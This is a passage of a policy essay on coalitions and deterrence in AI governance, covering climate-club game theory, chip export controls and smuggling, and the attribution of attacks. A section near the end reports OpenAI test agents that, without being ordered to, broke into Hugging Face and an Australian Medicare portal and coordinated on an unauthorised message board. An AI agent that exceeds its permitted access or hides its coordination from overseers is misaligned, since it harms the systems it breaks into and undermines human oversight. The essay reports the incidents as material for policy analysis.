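Economists call such a group a club. In *Climate Clubs*, William Nordhaus (2015) gives four conditions for a successful one: the members share something that benefits them all, each member gains more than it contributes, members can exclude or penalise outsiders with little loss to themselves, and no member wants to leave.

Cuts in carbon emissions don't meet these conditions by themselves, because outsiders benefit from the better climate too. Nordhaus therefore adds a tariff on imports from non-members. In one example, the other rich countries have formed a club that requires a carbon price of $25 a ton, and the United States must decide whether to join. The table shows its net benefit in billions of dollars a year.

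| American choice | No tariff | 4% tariff |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 7.0 | −8.6 |
| Join | −1.2 | 35.5 |

The United States does better by staying out of the coalition unless members impose the tariff, in which case joining is better by $44.1 billion a year. Much of this change comes from what members gain by taxing the remaining outsiders' goods, so punishing outsiders is profitable in this model. By contrast, a seller loses customers by withholding chips.

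Nordhaus simulated 15 regions under 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. No region joined when the tariff was zero. At low carbon prices, small tariffs brought in most or all of them. At $100 a ton, even a 10% tariff did not bring in every region, and with medium tariffs the world's average carbon price was lower than under a $50 target, because so many regions chose to pay the tariff rather than join. Nordhaus also assumed that outsiders would not retaliate, which is doubtful if the outsider is China.

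### Why deep commitments attract few members

Scott Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) examines treaties that no outside authority can enforce, so each state stays only while it gains from staying. A study for the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, works through an example with ten identical countries. Each country pays for its own pollution cuts, and all ten benefit from the total.

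| Countries in the treaty | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – |

Once three countries have joined, an outsider receives 6,200 but would receive only 5,600 as the fourth member, so no fourth country joins. Each new member leads the group to make larger cuts, which cost members more and give outsiders a bigger free benefit. The three-country treaty achieves about 12% of the gain that full cooperation would bring.

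The number of countries that can sustain full cooperation depends on the problem. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, finds that three are too many for some problems, while 200 are few enough for others. Large groups can hold together when states would take most of the required action without an agreement. FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* suggests that this helps to explain the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. American officials estimated that, even if the United States acted alone, the controls would bring it $1,373 billion in benefits at a cost of $21 billion.

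Some AI rules probably resemble the ozone case. A country that tests models before release protects its own hospitals and banks from those models, whatever other countries do. A ban on training more capable models would require a much larger sacrifice, and a country that stayed out could share in the safety while continuing its own research. So a coalition for testing could probably grow much larger than one for a ban.

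The two theories also show what a coalition should offer. Protection from an engineered pandemic reaches outsiders as well as members, which encourages free-riding. But members can keep chips and cloud access to themselves. An AI coalition would have to use these exclusive benefits to reward members for providing benefits that outsiders also receive.

### Two designs for AI

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposes a coalition of democracies in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment and deny them to adversaries. They would coordinate rules on cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI, and their police and intelligence agencies would work together against misuse, including terrorists' attempts to build biological weapons. They would also defend each other, spread AI's economic benefits among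 themselves and reject AI-powered repression at home. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and admit other countries that met its standards, ideally until the whole world had joined.

Much of this plan concerns dominance. Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines, and denying chips to China serves the aim of staying ahead whether or not it stops any criminals. Anthropic also competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in the controls. The plans for testing and police cooperation are more relevant to misuse. At home, Amodei wants independent experts to test powerful models and the government to be able to block dangerous ones. The coalition would coordinate such rules internationally.

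*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), an earlier plan, gives safety rules a more central role. Members would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits widely and keep dangerous capabilities from non-members. The shared benefits would compensate members for the burden of regulation, and the limits on non-members would stop them from undermining that regulation. O'Keefe says the United States and its allies contribute more than 90% of the value of the AI chip supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes 90% of advanced AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them.

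Each member would write common standards into its own law. The coalition would check compliance through inspections and reviews by other members, as bodies that fight nuclear proliferation and financial crime already do. A member that broke the rules could lose access to frontier hardware and software.

O'Keefe warns that a state might collect its share of chips and model weights and then leave. The coalition would be wise to offer benefits through cloud services where it can, because the remaining members could switch off a departing state's account more easily than they could recover its chips. O'Keefe also thinks the plan would work best if private companies continue to do most frontier development, because governments may be less strict with their own military projects and with companies they regard as national champions.

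The United States came close to creating a simpler club in 2025. In its last days, the Biden administration published a rule that divided the world into three groups for chip exports and placed almost no restrictions on a small group of close allies (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). In May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Anton Leicht notes in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that countries such as India did little to contest the group they were placed in. Governments that do not yet see the value of advanced chips will not accept costly obligations to get them.

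### Pax Silica

The largest existing AI coalition, the American-led Pax Silica, requires much less of its members. Its founding declaration does not appear to bind signatories as a treaty would, and Taiwan has endorsed it without signing, according to Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions*. The coalition aims to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals to computing. By June 2026, 24 countries belonged to it and 35 had endorsed a related statement on AI, according to IANS's *AI security* (2026). The EU joined that month, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

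The June statement even points away from the safety rules that Amodei and O'Keefe want. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that the signatories committed to pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation. In The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026), Jacob Helberg, the American official who leads the initiative, calls innovation and investment part of the surest path to prosperity. The coalition's projects include $50 million in aid for a logistics platform in Panama, a manufacturing course developed with Stanford University and an economic zone in the Philippines.

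On 15 November, the United States and nine other countries (Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain) signed the San Francisco Declaration, published in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). It defines the technologies and infrastructure they want to protect, mentions the misuse of sensitive technology as a danger, and proposes five working groups, including one on security and resilience. It sets no limits on AI models, requires no tests, and has no penalties for countries that ignore it.

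Membership does not guarantee privileged access to chips either. Singapore signed the November declaration, and in the same month Washington imposed licence requirements on chip sales to Singapore because of the risk of smuggling. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore did not want companies to use it as a conduit, but added, "We do not enforce America's export controls", quoted in The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). If a member neither receives the main benefit nor enforces the main rule, the coalition is not yet a club in Nordhaus's sense. It could become one, because its members control much of the supply chain. So far, it has shown only that many governments will join when joining requires little of them.

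### Could middle powers act without Washington?

Countries other than the two AI leaders, the United States and China, could form their own coalition, and some took a small step towards one when they signed the Call for Control in September. Leicht doubts that such efforts can achieve much, arguing that these governments have no leverage over the two leaders and know less than them about AI. The leaders might also see a proposal from middle powers as an attempt to catch up.

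The claim about leverage is too sweeping. The Netherlands, South Korea and Japan supply things that chipmakers need, but a government that used this leverage against Washington could lose access to American chips and models. A coalition of such countries could more easily set common testing rules that companies would have to meet to sell in its markets.

Leicht expects governments to reach serious agreements mainly in response to a crisis, such as a cyberattack or an engineered pathogen that threatens whole countries. Middle powers with mediation experience, such as Switzerland and Qatar, could be useful then if their officials understood AI and had narrow proposals ready.

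### Obey, cheat or stay out

A coalition needs its members to follow the rules after joining. A simple model written with AI developers in mind compares three choices (the letters have new meanings here):

| Choice | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Join and obey | V − C − p_honest·F |
| Join and cheat | V + G − H − p_cheat·F |
| Stay out | 0 |

V is the value of membership, C the cost of obeying, G the extra gain from cheating, H the cost of hiding it and F the loss from a sanction. A cheater suffers the sanction with probability p_cheat, and an honest member suffers it by mistake with probability p_honest. Obeying is better than cheating when

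(p_cheat − p_honest)·F > G + C − H

C appears on the right because a cheater avoids the cost of obeying. G must therefore leave out that saving, or it would be counted twice. A cheater that still files reports and hosts auditors to appear compliant saves only part of C. The probabilities are of being sanctioned, so a violation that the coalition discovers but forgives does not count towards p_cheat.

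Suppose V is 50, C is 20, G is 35 and H is 10, with p_cheat at 0.5 and p_honest at 0.05. The sanction, F, must then exceed 45 / 0.45 = 100 to deter cheating, but stay below 30 / 0.05 = 600 so that the risk of a wrongful penalty doesn't make it better not to join. If F is 150, obeying is worth 22.5 and cheating is worth 0. But if p_cheat falls to 0.25, cheating is worth 37.5 and becomes the best choice.

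In the model, V can also grow with the share of the world's AI capacity that the coalition covers and verifies. If V is 100 times that share and F is 150, joining is worthwhile only once the coalition covers more than 27.5%. Below that point, the founders need some other reason to join. Above it, growth attracts more members, whereas in the FAO example growth makes staying out more attractive. Both effects would probably occur in an AI coalition, since some of its benefits would go only to members and others would also reach outsiders.

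The result changes when the member is a state, because no court can force a state to pay a fine as it can a company. If the worst penalty is expulsion, the penalty F roughly equals V, the value of membership. With both at 50, obeying is worth 27.5 and cheating is worth 50, and the coalition would have to catch and expel more than 95% of cheaters to make obeying the better choice. If it caught only half of them, the original p_cheat of 0.5, membership would have to be worth more than 100. The coalition must therefore offer much larger benefits or add penalties from outside the agreement, such as tariffs.

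A state that stays out also gets some of the safety that members provide, just as the United States gained $7 billion a year outside the climate club when there was no tariff. A government can also hide violations behind secrecy laws and military bases, which lowers H. Even with good evidence, members may hesitate to expel a powerful state. This is a particular problem for the American-led plans, because the United States itself supplies many of the benefits it would lose if expelled.

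### What the chip controls have achieved

American controls on chip exports are the best available test of whether exclusion works. David Feith writes in an analysis for the Hudson Institute that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as the best from Huawei, China's main supplier. He cites an estimate that the AI chips Huawei produces in 2026 will have about 1–2% of the total computing power of those produced by America. Executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have spoken publicly about shortages.

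These figures show a large gap, but not how much of it the controls caused, since Nvidia was already ahead when they began. The shortages are more direct evidence of the controls' effect, because Chinese companies would presumably buy more Nvidia chips if they could. Amodei calls the controls a major contributor to the American lead, which seems reasonable, though nobody knows what Chinese companies would have built without the controls.

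Washington has also weakened its own policy. From December 2025 to May 2026, it approved the sale to China of nearly 900,000 chips that were advanced but not top of the line, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. The Korea Times reported that the Pentagon has linked some of the buyers to China's armed forces.

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could also rent advanced chips abroad. They lease about 65% of the data centre capacity in the Malaysian state of Johor. New rules require overseas data centres that serve customers in countries such as China, Russia and Iran to identify who is using their chips. The rules have largely cut off Chinese AI laboratories from newer chips, according to The Standard's *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* (2026), but it is too early to tell how well they will last.

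### How much leaks through

The most detailed estimate of smuggling comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI. It puts the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 as equal to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

Epoch AI's first method started with known cases of chips that went missing outside China, adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, and gave a middle estimate of about 530,000. Its second method multiplied the number of sellers in China by the volume each one handled, and gave about 700,000. Both required a lot of guesswork. In the first, Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists had probably detected about a quarter of the trade, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. Two alleged schemes, one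 involving employees of the server maker Super Micro and the other the Singaporean company Megaspeed, account for nearly nine-tenths of the known cases by computing power.

Other estimates are similar. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand (CNAS (2025)). Epoch AI's estimate for that year is 169,000. The two estimates are not fully independent, because Epoch AI borrowed much of the think tank's method for estimating sales inside China. Trade records provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

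Judging by the known cases, violations are easy to hide. Smugglers allegedly set up dummy servers to fool American inspectors and used a hairdryer to remove serial numbers, according to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have*. Salespeople often carry out the inspections, even though they have an incentive to sell. Once the chips reach China, vendors can sell them legally. Technical checks on chips' locations could make smuggling harder, but Nvidia has opposed a bill that would require them.

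Chip controls can slow a national programme even when they leak, because a country with a third less computing power can train fewer or smaller models. The controls do much less against misuse. If gathered in one place, the smuggled chips would be enough for about six of the 100,000-chip training runs that Barnett describes, but a criminal needs only a few to run an existing open-weight model.

### Dangers that ignore membership

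In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Toda Peace Institute, 2026), Jordan Ryan objects that the worst dangers do not stop at a coalition's borders. An engineered pathogen or an AI that escaped control would harm people whether or not their governments were members. Ryan argues that inspectors need access to the places where the risks are, which may be outside the coalition, and that states are more likely to follow rules they helped to write. Many developing countries are among the most exposed, yet Amodei's essay mentions them only as recipients of benefits.

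Ryan wants a UN process on verification, a central role for the most exposed states in setting standards, and a body with authority beyond any one coalition to certify and restrict the most dangerous systems. But broad participation does not guarantee verification. Ryan acknowledges that talks on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft after a decade of work.

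Supporters of coalitions can reply that attackers need a model, and that coalition members produce many of the best ones. Suppose there are 100 attempted attacks a year. Eighty use members' models and have a 10% chance of success, while twenty use weaker outside models and have a 5% chance. On average, nine attacks succeed. If the coalition's safeguards cut the chance of success with members' models to 1% and no attackers switch, fewer than two succeed. If every attacker switches to outside models, five succeed, which is still fewer than nine. But if the outside models then become as good as the members' models were without the safeguards, ten succeed and the coalition no longer reduces the number of successful attacks.

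In this invented example, a coalition can reduce misuse even if it leaves out important states, but the benefit depends on outside models remaining weaker. Chip controls can help keep them weaker, and members could use the time to strengthen defences, some of which, such as vaccines, also protect outsiders. To support the coalition's legitimacy, O'Keefe would leave membership open to most states willing to follow the rules and let the countries that receive benefits lead in defining their needs.

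Exclusion also gives rivals a reason to develop their own technology. Jensen Huang of Nvidia argues that keeping American chips out of China strengthens Chinese chipmakers. Huang has a commercial interest in selling there, but recent events give his argument some support. Huawei has brought forward its next-generation chip by nine months, to early 2027, and DeepSeek will reportedly train its next major model on Huawei chips, according to The Standard.

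Coalition supporters' best reply is that China wants its own chip industry anyway, and that controls on manufacturing equipment slow its development. Judging by Feith's figures, Huawei is still far from replacing Nvidia. But O'Keefe concedes that if China did succeed, a coalition without it would be seriously weakened. MIRI's proposed treaty avoids this problem by including China from the start. A Western coalition has the most to offer Beijing while China still needs foreign chips, so China would be harder to recruit once it is self-sufficient.

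## Can threats deter those who would misuse AI?

Most of the people who might attack with AI are beyond the reach of a coalition's threat to expel a member or a great power's threat to sabotage a rival's data centre. To deter them, a government must be able to identify them, threaten something they value, and convince them that it will carry out the threat. Armies, state-backed hackers, criminals and terrorists differ on all three counts. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary hacking and terrorism, because attacks that rely on AI are too recent for researchers to tell whether penalties reduce them.

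### States

States have the most to lose, and they seem to hold back from the worst cyberattacks. *Beyond Denial* (Siebens and Pytlak, 2025), a Stimson Center report that Microsoft funded, notes that severe attacks are fairly rare, perhaps because governments expect consequences. Spying and lesser disruption are constant. Governments seldom say exactly what they would punish, so rivals probe until someone reacts. Governments also avoid harsh penalties for espionage because they spy too and don't want the same treatment.

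Many governments have therefore relied on better defences and hoped that attackers would give up. Siebens and Pytlak doubt that this discourages many attackers. A hacker who fails loses at most some code, whereas an army that fails to take a town loses soldiers and equipment. The hacker also learns something about the target's defences that may help next time.

This is a good argument that defence alone deters little, but it doesn't show that punishment deters more. The United States has imposed sanctions on hundreds of people and organisations for cyberattacks since 2015. Siebens and Pytlak say the effect needs more study, and that publicly accused countries do not appear to have changed their behaviour much. They blame vague red lines and inconsistent enforcement. They may be right, but their explanation is hard to test, because one can blame any failure of deterrence on too little punishment.

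Chinese commercial espionage is a more encouraging case, in which pressure may have worked for a while on a government that valued its trade with the United States. In May 2014 the United States indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking, and the following year it threatened sanctions. In September 2015, Xi Jinping and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets for its companies. The security firm FireEye reported in 2016 that break-ins by China-based groups had fallen by about 90% in two years. The fall began in mid-2014, after the indictments but more than a year before the agreement, and FireEye thought that Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces had also contributed. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

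### State-backed groups and the Binance theft

Even when investigators know who the hackers are, they may struggle to show whether a state directed them. But identifying those responsible for cryptocurrency theft can now be very fast.

On about 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The cryptocurrency-tracing firms TRM Labs and Chainalysis blamed a North Korean group within a day, and the FBI did so on 31 October, according to Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026). The FBI calls the group TraderTraitor. A monitoring team from 11 countries describes it as a state-sponsored unit that began under North Korea's spy agency, according to Financial Express' *What is TraderTraitor?* (2026). Pyongyang has long denied such accusations and in March called them "absurd slander".

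AI played a limited part in the theft. The thieves hijacked one of Binance's own AI tools, but security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post in November that the other steps needed no AI. The theft matters here mainly as a test of what happens once investigators have named the attacker.

The FBI had already blamed TraderTraitor for stealing $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025. Twenty months later, it blamed the group for a theft four times as large. On the day of the second accusation, Donald Trump said the culprit was still unknown and that, if the FBI was right, "we'll talk to North Korea about it" (The Korea Times, *Trump says US will talk to N. Korea*, 2026). A week later, the State Department urged other governments to enforce existing sanctions, and South Korea had not decided whether to add its own (The Korea Times, *US calls for coordinated action against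 N. Korean cyber threats*, 2026).

Washington had announced new sanctions the day before the theft, over a separate scheme in which North Koreans use false identities to get IT jobs. CBS News' *Treasury sanctions 10 North Koreans and Russians over IT worker fraud scheme* described transactions by two men who had moved about $4 million in total, less than a thousandth of the amount stolen from Binance.

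By a rough calculation, a penalty would have to cost North Korea more than $33 billion to deter the theft, about as much as South Korea's central bank estimates the North produces in a year. Tether, Circle and other companies helped to freeze close to $3 billion within a day, which left the thieves with at most about $3.3 billion. If they expected a one in ten chance of punishment, the penalty would have to be more than ten times that amount to make the theft unprofitable on average. It is hard to think of a peaceful penalty on that scale for a country already under heavy sanctions, and the North's nuclear weapons make a military one very dangerous.

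Freezing money faster looks more promising. At the same odds, each additional $1 billion frozen reduces the necessary penalty by $10 billion. Freezing money also helps even if no government is willing to punish anyone, but it does nothing against a group that wants to destroy rather than steal.

North Korea is an extreme case because it has so little trade left to threaten. A government with more to lose might react differently to the same accusation. But better attribution would not have made much difference here, since the FBI named a culprit within days and the US president publicly doubted the finding.

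### Criminals

Criminals can lose their money and their freedom, but only if police can reach them. Many stay in countries that won't extradite them and risk arrest only when they travel, so long prison sentences are a weak threat to them.

In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019) tested how police action affected "booter" services, which knock websites offline for a small fee. They compared the number of attacks before and after each intervention, using five years of data.

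| Intervention | Change in attacks worldwide |
|---|---|
| Well-publicised court cases | No consistent effect |
| Closing a single booter service | A brief fall |
| Closing a large online market for booters | A fall lasting 13 weeks |
| The FBI's closures and arrests of December 2018 | A fall of about a third for at least ten weeks |

The court cases were the clearest warning to other offenders, but they had the least consistent effect. The broad operations worked better, but they also removed the services, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall in attacks came from fear. A British campaign offers some evidence that warnings can work. The National Crime Agency bought online advertisements telling people who searched for booters that using them was illegal, and attacks in Britain stopped growing while attacks in the United States continued to rise. Many of the customers were young and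 probably had not thought about being caught.

An AI company can close the account of someone who uses its model for crime, much as police can shut down a booter site, which sells denial-of-service attacks. Nobody can cut off access to an open-weight model that the criminal has already downloaded. Police would then have to deter the person or shut down another service that the crime depends on, such as one that launders the money.

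Governments can also pressure the country where the criminals live. In May 2021 a ransomware gang that American officials believed was based in Russia shut down Colonial Pipeline, a major supplier of fuel to the eastern United States. The following month, President Joe Biden gave Vladimir Putin a list of 16 kinds of infrastructure that were off limits to attack. In January 2022 Russian police arrested members of another gang, REvil, saying they had acted at the request of the United States. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month, and cooperation largely ended. Russia could evidently find the criminals when it wanted to, but the episode was too short to show whether Biden's warning, the wider negotiations or some other motive led to the arrests.

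### Terrorists and the people they need

Trager and Zagorcheva (2006) argue in *Deterring Terrorism* that governments can deter terrorism by threatening the people a terrorist organisation depends on, including financiers, suppliers, recruiters and those who shelter its members. Some of these people have businesses, families or territory to lose and are less committed than the attacker. A government can threaten them early in a plot, before anyone has a weapon. The paper is a reply to the common claim that nobody can deter terrorists because they are irrational, care too much about their cause or have no fixed address to retaliate against.

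Even committed leaders may hold back if an attack would damage their political aims. Trager and Zagorcheva argue that the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, which wanted self-rule in the southern Philippines, distanced itself from more extreme groups, including Abu Sayyaf, partly because of the risk that the United States would get involved in the conflict. Such a threat has little effect on people who want mass death for its own sake.

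AI could weaken this form of deterrence by reducing the number of people a plot needs. Suppose a plot needs five helpers, and threats have a 30% chance of deterring each one. If they decide independently and nobody can replace them, the chance that all five go ahead is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If an AI model does the work of three of them, the chance that the other two both go ahead is 49%, even though the threats are just as likely to deter each person.

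Governments could try to deter the companies that terrorists would use, instead of the terrorists' helpers. An AI developer, a cloud provider or a DNA manufacturer can be found and has money to lose, so a government can threaten it with fines or prosecution if it is careless. This may well work better than threatening the attacker, as long as the attacker still needs the company.

### Would a state give terrorists a dangerous model?

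Lieber and Press (2013) argue in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* that it would be far too risky for a government to give terrorists a nuclear bomb in the hope that nobody would trace the attack back to it. They studied a decade of terrorist attacks and found that investigators usually identified the group responsible when many people died. Investigators did so for 97% of attacks that killed ten or more people in the United States or a major American ally.

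They argue that the state behind the group would then be fairly easy to find, because few states sponsor terrorism and most groups have only one sponsor. In their view, Pakistan was the only sponsor that had nuclear weapons or enough material to make one. A government that understood this would see giving away a bomb as almost the same as using one itself.

The 97% figure comes from attacks with conventional weapons, often by groups that wanted credit. It might also hold for a visible attack with AI, such as one that caused explosions at chemical plants, but it is less likely to hold for an engineered disease, which could spread for weeks before anyone suspected an attack.

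The second half of the argument applies poorly to software. Nuclear material is scarce, but a state can give away a copy of a model and keep the original, and the recipient can make as many copies as it likes. If thousands of people have downloaded the same open-weight model, identifying it as the one used in an attack provides almost no evidence of who helped the attackers. The argument may still apply to a secret model that only one or two governments have, but its owner could claim that someone stole it.

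When a model runs on a company's own computers, the company can keep records of who asked for what, which could make some attacks easier to trace than they were before AI. An attacker who expects this is likely to use a stolen account or a downloaded model.

### Tracing a biological attack

Attribution has been much slower in biology than in cryptocurrency. According to Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, it took nearly twenty years to establish that a laboratory accident caused the 1979 anthrax release from a Soviet weapons plant at Sverdlovsk. The FBI took seven years to attribute the anthrax letters of 2001 to Bruce Ivins, an American government scientist. Ivins died before any trial, and a 2011 review by the US National Research Council found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax in the letters came from. The origin of Covid-19 is still disputed.

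Investigators need early samples, reference material to compare them with, and a clear picture of how the disease spread. Doctors may need the same scarce samples. Police want to preserve evidence for a trial, while health officials want to share it quickly so that others can work on treatments. No single American authority is in charge of settling such conflicts.

Genetic analysis has improved. Laboratories differ in which pieces of DNA they use and how they join them, so an engineered organism may carry signs of who made it. Some laboratories also add a mark to identify their work. In a 2020 competition, a machine-learning system identified the correct laboratory for 81.9% of engineered plasmids, which are small rings of DNA that researchers commonly modify. A newer model, PlasmidGPT, was trained on more than 153,000 engineered plasmids.

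These systems can recognise only laboratories whose work appears in their training data. Public collections largely lack data from the high-security laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, and Sherwood-Randall and colleagues estimate that useful coverage would need ten to a hundred times as much data. If there were a 30% chance that the data included the guilty laboratory, and the system were right 82% of the time when they did, it would identify the right laboratory in about 25% of cases and, if it always gave a best guess, an innocent one in the other 75%.

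Even a correct match identifies only a laboratory, not a person or motive. A thief may have taken the organism, or an enemy may have copied the laboratory's methods to mislead investigators. Nobody yet knows whether AI will make such disguises easy, or how well investigators could trace a pathogen designed entirely by AI. The United States has no national system for combining genetic evidence with medical, police and intelligence data.

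Sherwood-Randall and colleagues nevertheless think that better attribution would deter attacks, because attackers could not be confident of staying hidden. They want the US government to demonstrate publicly its ability to trace attacks before one occurs. This could work on a cautious government, which has to fear exposure even many years later. It is less likely to work on a small group that expects to be dead or famous by then. For now, the slow record of attribution probably reassures both.

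### A state's duty to stop attacks from its territory

International law makes a state responsible for private attackers who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. Paying or tolerating a group may not meet that test. A state also has a duty of due diligence, which means it must not knowingly let people use its territory to commit wrongful acts against other states.

The classic case on a state's responsibility for dangers in its territory is Corfu Channel, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1949. Mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British warships and killed more than 40 sailors. The court held that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships, though it did not find that Albania had laid them. Albania took more than forty years to agree to a settlement, which suggests that such rulings are hard to enforce.

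The victim of an attack using AI would have to show that the host government knew, or must have known, about it and failed to take reasonable steps. That may be possible when a gang works openly for years, but not when someone rents computing power for an afternoon. The United States and Britain doubt that due diligence is yet a binding rule in cyberspace, although UN members accepted a voluntary version in 2015. If a state breaks its obligations, the victim may respond with countermeasures, which are otherwise illegal acts that stop short of force. Siebens and Pytlak find that governments are often reluctant to use them.

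Some threats against host states go much further. In 2001 the United States demanded that the Taliban hand over the leaders of al-Qaeda, and overthrew the Taliban government when it refused. The threat failed even though it was credible and the punishment was severe. A country with nuclear weapons could ignore such a demand more safely. A weak government might want to comply but be unable to find the attackers, in which case help with policing would achieve more than a threat.

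### Break-ins that nobody ordered

Two break-ins by OpenAI's agents in 2026 show how much harder it is to attribute an attack that no person ordered. In the first, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. In the second, an agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme.

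| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 11–13 July | 19 June |
| Victim noticed | By 16 July | Only after OpenAI wrote |
| OpenAI knew its agents were responsible | After 16 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI contacted the victim | About 20 July | 10 September |
| Public learned of OpenAI's role | 21 July | 23 September |

Before the Hugging Face breach, an OpenAI team saw models under test reaching the open internet in late May, and an alert in June did not stop the evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI acknowledged in an August technical report that it had missed or failed to act on several warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

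Hugging Face found the July intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole attack, but did not say whose system it was. Satter, Seetharaman and Cai's *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation as saying that OpenAI recognised its role only after that announcement, by which time someone had already alerted the FBI. OpenAI said that the article contained several inaccuracies but did not specify them.

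OpenAI later gave its own account at a security conference, which Willison (2026) summarised in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. According to his summary, the company investigated internally and asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials. Only after learning that Hugging Face had already cancelled the credentials did OpenAI realise that its agents were behind the attack. OpenAI (2026) announced this on 21 July.

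Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents had coordinated the attack on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI set the terms of the inquiry and limited it to the week of the attack, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. METR used AI to help analyse the records, and its chief scientist said the AI often accepted the agents' reasoning too readily. Hugging Face had also relied largely on AI to investigate the break-in, so the same weakness could affect attribution elsewhere.

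OpenAI, not the Australian government, discovered the breach of the government's systems. It found the breach in August while reviewing old test runs, and nearly a month later emailed an address that members of the public use to report security flaws. Staff noticed the message about 36 hours later, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). On 15 September they confirmed the flaw and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

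Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay in telling the government about the breach and said investigators would also ask why government systems had missed it (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). OpenAI attributed the delay to checking the facts, and a government taskforce is considering whether anyone committed an offence (ITPro, *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI apologised for the delay on 29 September (Smalley and Greig, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, 2026).

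Australia learned who was responsible because the company told it. Penalties for such accidents could make developers more careful, but they could also discourage them from reporting the accidents. If a company that reports a breach is fined 10, and one that hides it has a one in ten chance of being caught, the fine for hiding must exceed 100 for reporting to be cheaper on average. American companies had no general duty to report these incidents, as the congressman Suhas Subramanyam complained to The Indian Express. Such a duty would also inform the US government of attacks from its own territory, so it could no longer claim not to know about them.

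### What would settle the question

Governments could learn much more about cyber deterrence by recording attempted attacks as well as successful ones. They could compare groups that faced sanctions or indictments with similar groups that did not, over at least a year, and check whether the same people had changed names or targets. If only the punished groups made fewer attempts, rather than just succeeding less often, that would be good evidence that punishment deters. It would also help to know whether North Korea's thefts fall when exchanges freeze more of the stolen money, when governments impose larger penalties, or in neither case.

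In biology, investigators could run blind trials with harmless organisms. Some samples should come from high-security laboratories, some from laboratories missing from the database, and some from teams trying to disguise their work. The trials should measure how many weeks investigators take to identify a sample's source and how often they are wrong. Court records and captured documents from terrorism cases could show whether helpers refused to take part because they feared punishment, or whether AI had made them unnecessary.

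For the rarest and worst attacks, a period without incidents is weak evidence that threats work. Twenty years without an attack would still be compatible with a risk of up to 14% a year, using the usual 95% standard. It also would not show whether threats had deterred the attackers, defences had stopped them, or nobody capable had wanted to try.

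## Do several imperfect safeguards add up to a strong one?

When threats fail to deter an attacker, safeguards have to stop the attack. No safeguard in use today is reliable enough alone, so people who put defence first rely on several in series. The strength of the series depends on how good each safeguard is and on whether they tend to fail at the same time.

### The arithmetic of layers

Nuclear engineers adopted defence in depth because they could not foresee every fault. In a typical power reactor, metal cladding encloses the fuel, a steel vessel encloses the core and a containment building encloses the vessel. Radioactive material has to get through all three to reach the public. The psychologist James Reason later compared such protections to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. An accident happens when the holes line up. A single bad decision, such as a cut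 in the maintenance budget, can open holes in several slices at once.

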